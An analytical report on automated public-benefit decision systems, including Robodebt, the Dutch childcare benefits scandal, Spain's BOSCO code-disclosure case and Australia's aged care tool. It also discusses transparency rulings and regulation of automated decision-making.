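The scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, about A$3,300 per person. A further settlement in 2025 cost A$548.5 million and, by Carney's account, brought the total to A$2.4 billion. These two amounts add up to only A$2.3 billion, and the difference is probably compensation from an earlier class action.

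According to an older and narrower count from the University of Wollongong, about 567,000 debts were based on averaging, and the government conceded in 2020 that some 470,000 debts were false. If all of those came from averaging, the method was wrong about 83% of the time. The percentage is rough because, as the university notes, nobody has published a consistently reliable error rate.

According to the summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public was criticising Robodebt heavily by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019. Whiteford (2021) cites evidence that the government ignored signs of unlawfulness as early as 2017. That year, the tribunal ruled against averaging in individual cases, and the department accepted those rulings without changing the scheme for everyone else. In 2020, the government settled the class action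 and reduced the averaged debts to zero. Someone who received a false debt notice in 2016 could therefore have waited four years for the debt to be cancelled and nine years for the last settlement.

A reasoning trace would have accurately recorded the warehouse worker's calculation: income 800, benefit due 150, benefit paid 500. It would have been more useful if it had also recorded the source of each number, since the man had reported an income of 0 and the 800 was an average. eFLINT's open types offer stronger protection, because the software would have stopped at the missing payslip and prompted an official for input instead of using an average as a guess.

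Someone would have had to encode the duty to prove the income for each fortnight, and the department was the body least likely to do so. The scheme was cheap to run because no official had to look into each case. People who disregard a tribunal's rulings would probably also disregard an emergency stop button, or have it removed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, Dutch courts approved a harmful rule on childcare benefits. Parents receive an advance from the tax administration towards the cost of registered childcare and pay the rest themselves. The tax administration took the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share had no right to any benefit for that year.

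Suppose a year of childcare costs 12,000. The benefit covers 10,000, and the parents should pay the other 2,000 but can prove only 1,500. On the all-or-nothing reading, they have to repay the full 10,000. On a proportionate reading, they would keep a share of the benefit based on the 11,500 they can account for, which is 10,000 × 11,500 / 12,000, or about 9,583, and repay 417. The all-or-nothing reading thus creates a debt twenty times the 500 they cannot prove.

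Many parents did not learn which document was missing, so they could not look for it in time. Those who went to court mostly lost, because the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the strict reading. It abandoned that reading in October 2019, several years after the first mass recoveries. In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee found in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the legislature and the administrative courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned the following month.

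The scandal also involved a statistical risk model, which scored applications so that officials could examine the riskiest ones. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

The rule determined the size of the debts and the model influenced who got them, though accounts of the scandal often do not distinguish between the two. If the tax administration had chosen files by lottery, foreign parents would not have faced extra checks because of their nationality, but any selected family with the gap of 500 would still have owed 10,000. If the tax administration had kept the model and the court had adopted the proportionate reading, officials would still have singled out foreign parents, but a family with that gap would have owed 417.

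A norm-checking system would have applied the all-or-nothing rule correctly, because the highest court interpreted the law that way until October 2019. Every family would have received the demand for 10,000 sooner and more consistently. The software could have helped with procedural norms, for example by flagging a recovery when nobody had asked the parents for the missing receipt. This would have protected families who still had the receipt, but not those who had paid 500 too little.

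A trace that showed an unproven 500 next to a demand for 10,000 might also have made the disproportion obvious to an outsider. But a court had already found such demands lawful in individual cases, so the trace would probably have changed little, and it could not have covered the risk model.

Carney draws on research by Maarten Bouwmeester to explain why legal checks have failed in such cases in several countries. The causes include a lack of transparency, political pressure for strict conditions, complicated rules and appeals, and too little legal aid. Better software could address the lack of transparency and perhaps some of the complexity of the rules and appeals.

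### Wrong rules in Colorado and an outdated one in Australia

Colorado introduced the Colorado Benefits Management System in 2004 to decide on medical aid, food stamps and other support. Danielle Citron (2008) reports in *Technological Due Process* that programmers encoded more than 900 incorrect rules over the next three years, causing hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. One rule refused medical aid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that were not in any law. Another stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to state law.

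The figure of 900 counts rules, not people. A wrong rule about a rare illness may affect a dozen patients, while one about household income can affect everyone who applies. The figure does show that errors like those in the bankruptcy experiment also occur in large professional projects.

Citron argues that when an encoded rule departs from the law, the state has in effect adopted a new rule without the public procedure that American agencies must normally follow. Citron also wanted automated systems to keep a record of how they reach their decisions.

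Such a trace would have helped in Colorado if it had included legal references. A patient's lawyer could have asked which article set the income limit for cancer patients, and the program could not have cited one because none existed. Without those references, a norm-checking system would have been no use, because it would have contained the same wrong rules and reported that officials were following them.

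Software that applies a rule correctly can also become wrong when the law changes. In 2022 Australia changed the law to give officials discretion over whether to cut off payments to job seekers who miss their compulsory activities. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that nobody updated the software for more than two years, so it went on cancelling payments without officials exercising that discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examines why the department that had developed the legal change did not implement it. The department paused the cancellations in September 2024.

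A norm-checking system suits this case better than any other here, because the missing norm was procedural. With one more condition in its model, the checker would have flagged every cancellation that no official had considered. However, the people who forgot to update the payment software would also have had to update the checker. If they had left the old rules in it, it would have passed every unlawful cancellation. An authority could reduce this risk by making a separate team responsible for the checker.

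### South Africa's online grant

In May 2020 South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 (about US$23) a month to people with little or no income. In April 2022 new regulations made applications online-only and in many cases treated the software's decision as final, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Mark Gaffley. The software checked applicants against government databases and their bank accounts. Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026) gives the income limit as R624.

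The bank check could count any deposit as income, including a loan or money the applicant had received for someone else. If a woman's brother sends her R700 to pay for their mother's medicine, the software puts her above the limit. The same kind of mistake made the invented couple's tax remission fail because of a payment from a mother, but here it happened on a national scale.

The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government had estimated the target group at 18.3 million. The new rules may have deliberately and correctly excluded some of the people who lost the payment, so the fall does not measure the software's errors. Gaffley is also a director of the Global Center on AI Governance, which has joined the later appeal as a friend of the court.

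The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court in July 2023. On 23 January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. Judge Leonard Twala also said that the system's design had an "ulterior purpose", to exclude people (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people*).

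People whom the software refused could appeal, but again only online. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the two organisations' figures, which put the databases' rate of wrongful exclusion at 33% and the rejection rate for appeals at 99%. These are one side's figures, but if even a third of the people who appealed had been wrongly refused, a working appeal process would have reversed about 33 of every 100 decisions rather than one.

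A trace could have shown the R700 deposit and its date, and the woman could then have explained the deposit to anyone willing to listen. A norm-checking system would not have flagged the refusal, because the regulations allowed the check that led to it. The regulations breached the constitutional right to equality, which no one could reduce to a condition that software can test.

The online-only rule caused harm that no trace can record. People without a phone, an internet connection or the skill to fill in the form cannot apply, so there are no facts to enter and no refusal to explain. The authority could find these people only by comparing its applicants with a survey of poor people.

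The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. The judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills, and whether the government's kiosks and other help were enough. They reserved judgment, more than four years after the regulations took effect.

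### The Australian aged care tool

Three years after the Robodebt inquiry reported, Australians were again arguing about software that decides on public support. Assessors visit older people who need care and enter the people's answers and their own observations in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels for help at home, according to HelloCare (2025). A separate algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue. The health department says the tool is not artificial intelligence but a rule-based process laid down in the Aged Care Rules 2025. If that is right, the tool is a rule-executing program, and a complete trace should be easy to produce.

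The department's May 2025 guide still let assessors adjust the tool's results, but since 1 November 2025 they reportedly cannot. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate hearing that the decision was made in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget. Senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they could not override the algorithm.

The department's defence is that funding is limited and a standard method distributes it consistently. This is a serious argument, because officials who can override a tool may do so more readily for people they find sympathetic. The assessment system was also under pressure. *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the national audit office (ANAO), reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for 53.5 days on average. But a fixed result is consistent only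 about what the questions cover. An assessor may notice that a woman who can climb her stairs has stopped doing so since a fall, and the tool may have no question about that.

EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises an investigation published on 26 October 2026. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered its aged-care assessment tool unreasonably. Under current law, assessors cannot replace a result, even one they consider clinically inappropriate. Public information did not adequately explain how the answers produce a result, and the Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the results.

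The department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that those trials predated the current version of the tool and the current law. The investigation did not examine how often the tool's results were wrong or whether they were clinically sound.

Other figures suggest a problem but don't show how common it is. David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by an opposition politician, cites 989 requests for review in five months, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. That is a rise from about 14 a month to about 200, though publicity and the new law could account for some of it. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* gives what appear to be the outcomes of such requests: reviewers changed 132 decisions and upheld 92,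 and 215 people withdrew. As with the PIP appeals, the 59% success rate among decided reviews probably overstates the error rate. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the industry body Ageing Australia has collected over 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, but a collection of failures also can't show how often they occur.

The Australian Senate has voted for a bill that would let assessors overturn an aged care algorithm's result if they believe it has understated a person's needs or priority. The override could raise spending but not reduce it, which may explain some of the government's reluctance. When the Ombudsman recommended a similar power, the department only noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*,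 reports that a Senate committee again called for immediate legislation in November 2026. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027.

A tool built like the Amsterdam prototype would have let the assessor override a warning and confirm a higher funding level for the woman on the stairs. That option is quick to build, but Australian law had removed the assessor's power to make such a correction, so a norm-checking system that followed the law would have had to mark it as forbidden.

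## How citizens find out why a decision was made

People outside an authority can find mistakes in its software only if they can see enough of what it does. The Catala team found the error in the French family benefit simulator because the code was public. In Spain, the foundation Civio, which monitors public institutions, spent seven years demanding the code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity.

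### A refusal from the electricity company

The discount, called the *bono social*, protects vulnerable households from energy poverty. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025), which ended the case, describes the rules. Vulnerable households get 35% off the energy part of the bill, and severely vulnerable ones get 50%. Most qualify by having an income below a limit that rises with household size and with circumstances such as disability. Some groups qualify whatever their income, including large families and people on a minimum retirement or disability pension.

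Applicants send their papers to an electricity supplier, which enters the details into BOSCO. The program, which has access to tax and social security data, shows the supplier whether the applicant meets the requirements, and the supplier must follow the result. BOSCO is therefore a rule-executing program. In November 2024, Spain's data protection authority classified its results as automated decisions.

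The supplier sees only a yes or a no, or the reason the program could not complete the check. The court found this reasonable, because an electricity company does not need to know an applicant's income or whether she is a victim of domestic violence. But the ministry had not given applicants any other way to learn why they were refused. They received only a refusal from a private company and could easily have believed that the company had made the decision. They could complain to a consumer service, but without knowing what to argue against.

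Civio began reporting on the discount in 2017 and, with Spain's competition regulator, made a simple app that explained how to apply. According to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), the app helped over 300,000 people, and dozens of applicants called to report that they had been wrongly refused. These calls led Civio to ask how the program worked.

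Only 1.1 million of the 5.5 million people who might have qualified for the discount were receiving it at the time. The previous government had expected 2.5 million. Civio blamed the complicated application process, the faulty software and the lack of information about refusals. The figures don't show how much each of these contributed, and many of the other 4.4 million probably never applied, so BOSCO cannot have refused them.

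### What Civio asked for and what it got

On 17 September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for the program's technical specification, its test results, the source code in use and any other document that explained how it worked. The ministry did not answer, which counted as a refusal. In February 2019 Spain's Transparency Council, which handles complaints about access to public information, ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the code. The council considered the code protected by intellectual property law.

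The ministry supplied two documents. One described what the program did and how. The other listed test cases, each giving a situation an applicant might be in and the program's response.

Civio says the documents it received showed that BOSCO was turning down people who qualified. In court it named two errors: the program refused the discount to widows and asked large families for a consent that the law did not require. Test cases are useful to a lawyer who cannot program, because each one pairs a situation with an outcome and the lawyer only has to know whether the outcome is right.

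In December 2021, however, the first court to hear the case held that the same documents showed how the system worked and that it worked correctly, so Civio's claims about errors had no basis. The court added that when BOSCO could not complete a check, applicants were asked for more papers rather than refused. Yet the ministerial order, as the Supreme Court quotes it, requires the supplier to reject the application in that situation and pass on the reason.

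Both lower courts also accepted that releasing the code would be dangerous. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), the second ruling upheld a government report that said attackers might, for example, reach the tax agency's data or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

The state's other main argument was that BOSCO is only a tool, since the law determines whether a refusal is valid and anyone who disagrees with a refusal can go to court. Some administrative lawyers defend legal explanations on similar grounds, but they assume that the person has received a legal justification, which BOSCO's applicants had not.

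### Why the Supreme Court ordered disclosure

On 11 September 2025, nearly seven years after the request, the Supreme Court overturned both rulings and ordered the state to give Civio the code. It treated access to public information as a constitutional right, which an authority may limit only after weighing the interests on both sides. The lower court had not done this.

Intellectual property carried little weight in the balancing of interests. Copyright exists mainly to let creators earn money from their work, but the state wrote BOSCO to carry out a public task and does not compete with anyone.

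The court rejected the security argument because it was too general. The expert evidence was that disclosing source code makes the weaknesses of any program more serious. If that were enough, no authority would have to disclose code. The court added that outside readers can find weaknesses early, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. The code also contains no personal data about applicants.

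In favor of disclosing the code, the court considered the purpose of the discount, the lack of an independent body to supervise such programs, and the fact that an automated error recurs in every similar case. It concluded that a description of the program's functions was not enough, because only the code allows an exact check of whether the instructions match the law.

Civio's experience partly supports this conclusion. A description of a program reveals mistakes in its design, and apparently revealed some in BOSCO's. It cannot reveal coding errors, because it covers what the program should do, not what it actually does. The ministry's tests might catch some of these errors and miss others, as the Catala team's tests did.

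The judgment has limits that matter to other applicants. The court agreed with the state that BOSCO is neither a regulation nor an administrative act, although Civio had argued that the code works as the real rule for each applicant, much as Citron argued about Colorado's software. On the court's reasoning, people may be able to inspect such code but not challenge it as they could a regulation. The court also suggested conditions that could reduce the risks of disclosure, such as a ban on passing the code on or a duty of confidentiality. Its order imposes none, but under such conditions a foundation could find an error and be unable to publish the lines that caused it.

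The court also gave weight to the fact that BOSCO did not explain its results. The judgment therefore leaves room for an authority whose software produces a full reasoning trace to argue that nobody needs to see its code. That would be a poor argument, because a trace does not reveal an exception that the programmer left out.

### After the judgment

Civio wrote in its management report for 2025 that, at the end of the year, it was still waiting for the ministry to hand over the code. It made enforcing the judgment a goal for 2026. So at that point nobody outside the government could say whether BOSCO contained more errors than the ones Civio had already found.

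Delays like this are common in Spain. The same report counts 324 cases in which the central government failed to comply with a transparency ruling between 2015 and March 2025, and 942 at regional and local level.

Other authorities have also resisted the precedent set by the Supreme Court's BOSCO judgment. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (September 2026) reported that the government of Galicia and the region's transparency commission were refusing to share the model that matches unemployed people with job offers. They argued that publication would deprive them of a return on their investment, and cited unspecified security problems. The Supreme Court had rejected a similar security argument in BOSCO. The investment argument also looks weak after that judgment, at least if Galicia built the system for its own employment service and does not sell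 it.

*Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) describes a €25,000 grant for the next stage. Civio is preparing new requests that cite the judgment, including requests about algorithms used in social security and employment services. It will record agencies' arguments against disclosure and choose two or three cases to take to court. If each case takes as long as BOSCO did, they will do little to help people who are refused today because of a faulty program.

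### What a person can ask about their own case

A refused applicant usually wants an explanation of one decision, and EU data protection law gives a more direct right to that. In case C-203/22, which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk. The customer asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had reached that result, but received too little information to understand it.

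The court held that a person in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the software actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. It may be enough to tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result. The explanation is meant to let people express their view and contest the decision.

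If a company claims that explaining a decision would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person affected may see. National law cannot impose a blanket exclusion for trade secrets.

The same regulation applies to public authorities when software makes the decision on its own. The Spanish data protection authority has classified BOSCO this way, so a refused applicant should be able to rely on the ruling. The ruling would also cover a city that let software refuse tax remissions on its own. It may not help where an official uses a norm-checking system but really does make the decision, although the ordinary duty to give reasons still applies.

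To comply with the ruling, the city would only have to tell the invented couple with an income of 1,650 which limit applied, how it worked out their income and how far over the limit they were. A raw eFLINT trace would probably not be concise or intelligible enough.

The ruling requires authorities to explain what the software did but not to compare it with the law, so an authority could comply fully by clearly explaining how the software applied a misread rule.

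### Choices, data and assumptions

The Dutch Council of State faced a related problem in 2017 with AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen a farm, road or factory deposits on protected nature areas. Authorities used its results to decide on permits under a national nitrogen programme, and environmental groups challenged permits for livestock farms.

In its ruling of 17 May 2017, the Council of State warned that such software could become a black box for the people affected. They could not check how the authority had arrived at its decision, which put them at a disadvantage in court. The ministers responsible therefore had to publish all the choices, data and assumptions built into the software, in good time and without waiting for a request.

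This ruling goes further than the other two in some ways. It applies to decisions that software only partly automates, so it is the most relevant to a norm-checking system. It also puts the burden of disclosure on the government, whereas Civio had to ask and then sue. But it covers the developers' decisions and assumptions, and does not expressly require disclosure of the source code.

In August 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court applied much the same reasoning to software that values homes for municipal tax. It held that owners who dispute a valuation must be able to check the data, choices and assumptions behind it. This case concerns ordinary taxpayers more directly than the nitrogen dispute, in which the opponents were organisations with some expertise.

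Despite the disclosure, the Council of State ruled in May 2019 that authorities could not base permits on the nitrogen programme because it did not meet the requirements of EU nature protection law.

| Ruling | What the person affected gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| BOSCO, Spain, 2025 | No explanation of their own refusal | A precedent for requesting source code, possibly with conditions on its use |
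| C-203/22, EU, 2025 | An intelligible account of how software used their data to reach the result | Nothing directly |
| AERIUS, Netherlands, 2017 | The choices, data and assumptions behind the calculation, in time to contest it | The same material, without having to ask |

### What public registers leave out

All three rulings mainly help people who already know that software was involved. Several governments have set up public registers of their algorithms, which could inform those who don't.

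The United Kingdom made its standard for recording algorithmic tools mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. By January 2025 the register held only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. The number will have grown since, but it is hard to judge how complete the register is without a count of the tools in use.

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked government organisations which AI systems they were using or trying out, and 70 organisations reported 433 systems. Only 5%, or about 22, were in the public algorithm register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used. They reported their own systems, so the 433 excludes any they forgot or did not regard as AI, and the true share in the register could be lower than 5%.

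The definition of AI matters for norm-checking systems because many people would not apply the term to a program made of encoded rules. A survey of AI could leave out BOSCO even if it decided on the discount for millions of households.

An entry in a register also does not guarantee an algorithm's quality. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) tested nine algorithms against basic requirements, including control of performance, privacy and security, and three met them all. Nine is too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole government, but the auditors could look inside the systems, which a reader of a register cannot do.

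The Basque government's register of algorithms leaves out some systems and gives incomplete information about others. According to El Salto's *Casi la mitad de los algoritmos del Gobierno Vasco usan Microsoft* (2026), it lists 17 systems, eight of which use Microsoft or OpenAI products. No entry includes proof of an audit. The systems may still have been audited, but citizens cannot tell from the register. The employment service has a system that profiles jobseekers, and the housing department has one that groups applicants for subsidised housing by age, sex and income, without measures against discrimination. The register omits the systems that the Basque police use to score risks and analyse recordings.

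A widow refused by BOSCO could learn from a complete register that a ministry's program had made the decision and which ministry to ask. She might not learn this from the supplier's refusal. The register would still not include the reason BOSCO refused her.

### What advisers learn from refused applicants

Advisers see many refusals, so they can notice a pattern that no single applicant could. If several widows report the same kind of refusal, for example, the rule itself may be faulty. Civio was able to compare cases in this way when dozens of people called about the electricity discount.

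*Computer Says No!* (2019), by the British charity Child Poverty Action Group, used cases collected from welfare advisers across the country to examine universal credit, a monthly benefit that software calculates largely from digital records. The report found that the online statements often gave claimants too little information to check their award, and that claimants were not always properly told how to challenge it. Csatlós found the same lack of information in Hungarian court files, where a family learned only during a lawsuit why its childcare benefit had ended.

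Evidence from advisers' cases is useful for showing what a letter left out, because the adviser has the letter and often the correct answer. It cannot show how many people received such letters, because claimants go to advisers when something has gone wrong. Those who understood their letter have no reason to call, and those who wrongly believed it was correct do not call either, so the cases may overstate some problems and understate others.

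We also cannot tell from these cases how many claimants knew that software had decided their claims. A survey could ask a random sample of people who recently received decisions whether they believed software had made them, then compare the answers with the authority's records. BOSCO suggests that awareness may be low, since the refusal comes from an electricity company.

### Who can use the code and who can use the letter

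Neither the judgment nor Civio's summary explains exactly how BOSCO went wrong with widows, but an invented fault can illustrate what different kinds of disclosure would reveal. Suppose that whenever the program finds a pension, it checks only whether this is a minimum retirement or disability pension. If it isn't, the program refuses the discount without checking income. A widow with a widow's pension and an income below the limit would then be refused a discount she is entitled to.

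From a plain statement of reasons, the applicant would learn that she does not have a qualifying pension. This is true, and she might accept it. An adviser who knew the rules would read the letter and ask why nobody had checked her income. From an explanation of the kind required by C-203/22, she might also learn that she would have received the discount with a minimum retirement pension. That would make the fault easier to spot, because it is odd for the type of pension to matter so much in a scheme for people on low incomes.

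Someone who compared the code with the law would find a step that the program leaves out without anyone having to complain, but few people can do this. Even a small team of specialists needed about two months of work to rebuild the French housing benefits in code. A foundation, a university or an audit office can spend that much time on one program, but a refused applicant cannot.

Suppose a fault in the program denies 3,000 widows a discount, and one in 20 complains successfully after receiving a clear letter. Then 150 get the discount and the other 2,850 do not, unless someone notices the pattern. If someone reading the code finds the fault and the ministry searches its records, all 3,000 can get it. Now suppose the program is correct, but 3,000 people lost the discount because their tax data were out of date. Reading the code would not reveal the problem, but clear letters would still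 help 150 of them, because they could see the wrong figure.

| What went wrong | Register entry | Statement of reasons | Published code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data about the applicant are wrong | No help | The applicant can see the wrong figure | No help |
| An official misjudged the household | No help | The applicant can dispute the judgment if the letter gives the grounds | No help |
| The developer left out an exception | May name the law that the program applies | Helps if the applicant or an adviser knows the exception | An expert can find it for everyone |
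| The program counts every deposit as income, as in South Africa's grant | May mention the bank check | The applicant can explain the deposit, if anyone will listen | An expert can show that the fault is general |

Published code is also useful only if it is the code that the authority runs, so Civio asked for the version in production. An authority could fix an error after publication and leave the old version online, or publish an error-free version and run another. An outsider can check for this by entering the figures from the statement of reasons in a real letter into the published program and seeing whether it gives the same result.

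The letters could also make up for some of the missing code. If an adviser had ten letters from widows, and all of them mentioned the type of pension but none mentioned income, the adviser could work out roughly which step the program skips. BOSCO's refusals gave no reasons, so comparing them would not have revealed this.

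## Safeguards and trials before such systems are trusted

A clear letter or published code can help a widow whom BOSCO wrongly refuses only after the error. Some countries also require authorities to take certain steps before using such software. These rules cover different kinds of program, and several do not apply to a norm-checking system that leaves the decision to an official.

### Rules in Finland, Canada and the EU

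Amendments to Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since May 2023, allow an authority to automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgment or an official has already made that judgment. The software must follow rules that people drew up from the law in advance, so it cannot use a model that learns its criteria from data. In the invented case of the woman who rents a room from a friend, a Finnish official could decide whether the friend counts as her partner, and software could then add up the incomes and issue the refusal. She could ask a person to reconsider the refusal free of charge. A companion law on information management requires the authority to test the software, formally decide to use it, publish that decision and monitor the results.

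Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued for federal departments in 2019, requires a department to complete a questionnaire about each system. The score places the system at one of four levels of potential harm, ranging from brief, easily reversed effects to permanent ones. Departments must give notice and some explanation at every level. From level II a qualified expert must review the system, and at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. The government revised the directive in June 2025 and gave older systems until June 2026 to comply. The directive is an instruction to departments, not a statute, so a refused applicant has less to rely on in court. A refused tax remission would probably count as level I or II, where software could refuse on its own.

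The EU's 2024 AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential public benefits. Before first using such a system, a public body must assess its effect on fundamental rights, including who could suffer harm, how people will supervise the system and what happens if harm occurs. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the December 2027 date.

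The larger problem is that the definition of AI may not cover norm-checking systems. The Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules defined by people. On that reading, a model that scores benefit applicants for risk needs an assessment, but BOSCO and an eFLINT model do not, even though an error in an encoded rule can also lead to thousands of people being wrongly refused.

### Australia in 2026

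Australia has no general law on automated decisions. In 2023 the Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended a legal framework and a body to monitor and audit such systems. In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Carney finds too little detail in the announcement for real optimism, and criticises the government's 2024 consultation paper for neglecting monitoring and enforcement.

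Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) on 7 September. It would make agencies disclose where they automate decisions, let people override high-risk ones and give a fast right to review. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), she said in her speech that the government had accepted the commission's two recommendations on automation but implemented neither. Private members' bills seldom pass without government support.

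Parliament has meanwhile widened automation in one of the country's largest programmes, the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which had 774,456 participants in March 2026 (Parliamentary Library, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). A bill the government introduced in May let the scheme's agency use computer programs for administrative actions, expressly including those that involve discretion or evaluative judgment. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) wrote in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to a Senate committee, that they knew of no precedent for this in Australian law.

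Two hypothetical benefits illustrate the worry. One goes to everybody listed as a citizen in a database, and software can check that at least as accurately as an official. The other goes to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, so somebody has to judge how likely each applicant is to be poor without it.

The bill also made wrong results hard to correct. Only the agency's chief executive could replace one, and could not delegate the task. If software made one decision a year about each participant and 1% of them asked for a correction, the chief executive would receive about 7,700 requests a year, or 30 per working day. Brennan and colleagues add that the chief executive would have no duty to consider these requests, and that the arrangement would probably also restrict ordinary internal review.

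Amendments in July added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and an independent review of the whole law in 2029, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Seven days is too short to test a program, though it is long enough to read a description of one. Brennan and colleagues had asked for mandatory testing, but no such duty appears in the department's summaries of the amendments.

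The bill became law on 20 August 2026, and its automation provisions took effect a week later. *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026), a guide by the advocacy group People with Disability Australia, lists the government's assurances that software will apply only clear and objective rules, that matters needing judgment will go to a person, and that participants will keep their review rights. These assurances describe a much narrower use of software than the original bill allowed. Brennan and colleagues point out that the bill left the limits to an operating procedure that the chief executive writes and parliament cannot veto.

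A late change to the NDIS amendment illustrates a procedural norm that software could check. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the agency must now tell a participant that a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a response, and explain any decision to recover the money. Software could flag a recovery that started on day 20, but it could not determine whether the debt was real.

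| Rules | Before use | After use | A checker that leaves the decision to an official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, in force | Tests and a published decision to automate | Monitoring, and reconsideration by a person | Not covered |
| Canada, in force | Impact score, and expert review from level II | Notice, explanation and monitoring | Covered if it automates part of the decision |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties postponed | Assessment of fundamental rights | Explanation on request | Probably not covered if people wrote all the rules |
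| Australian disability law, in force | Details of certain arrangements seven days ahead | Review rights, and an evaluation in 2029 | Covered at most within the disability scheme |

### Carney's stress test

None of these rules shows how long a faulty system would survive. Carney explored this with a thought experiment about Australia's reforms since Robodebt, in which a government launches a scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality, so no court can end it on a point of law. Carney asked whether people would discover the flaw, whether they could get a review, whether one successful review would lead to a general fix, and whether the government would act.

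Discovery looks unlikely. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require agencies to state in their privacy policies that programs make significant decisions with personal data, but not how the programs work. The government also rejected the Royal Commission's advice to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents. Existing disclosure is poor. The Australian information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, and iTnews reports that four disclosed doing so. Some of the other 19 may not have used that authority, so the figure does not show how many agencies concealed automated decisions.

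Carney is more positive about the right to review as it exists on paper. Under Robodebt, the department avoided making the formal decision that a person needed before going to the tribunal. It also never appealed against some 210 rulings that went against it, which kept them out of public view. Reforms in 2024 let the new tribunal publish such rulings. But few people get that far. Roughly 400 of the false debts, or about one in 2,000, reached an outside review. Nobody could count how many people asked for an internal review, so the share who protested in some way must be higher.

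The president of the new tribunal must report systemic problems to ministers, agencies and a review council, so that one review can lead to a general fix. An agency then has three months to say what it has done. Robodebt produced 20,000 debts a week, so a similar scheme could add 260,000 before the agency's answer was due. The first referral concerned how the benefits agency had assigned people's earnings to payment periods, and the council declined to open an inquiry.

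Carney's evidence on whether governments act is mixed. Officials suspended recovery fairly promptly after the ruling on earnings, but the department waited ten months to act after it recognised the problem of unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments. The British government refused to change Universal Credit after similar rulings about earnings, saying that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

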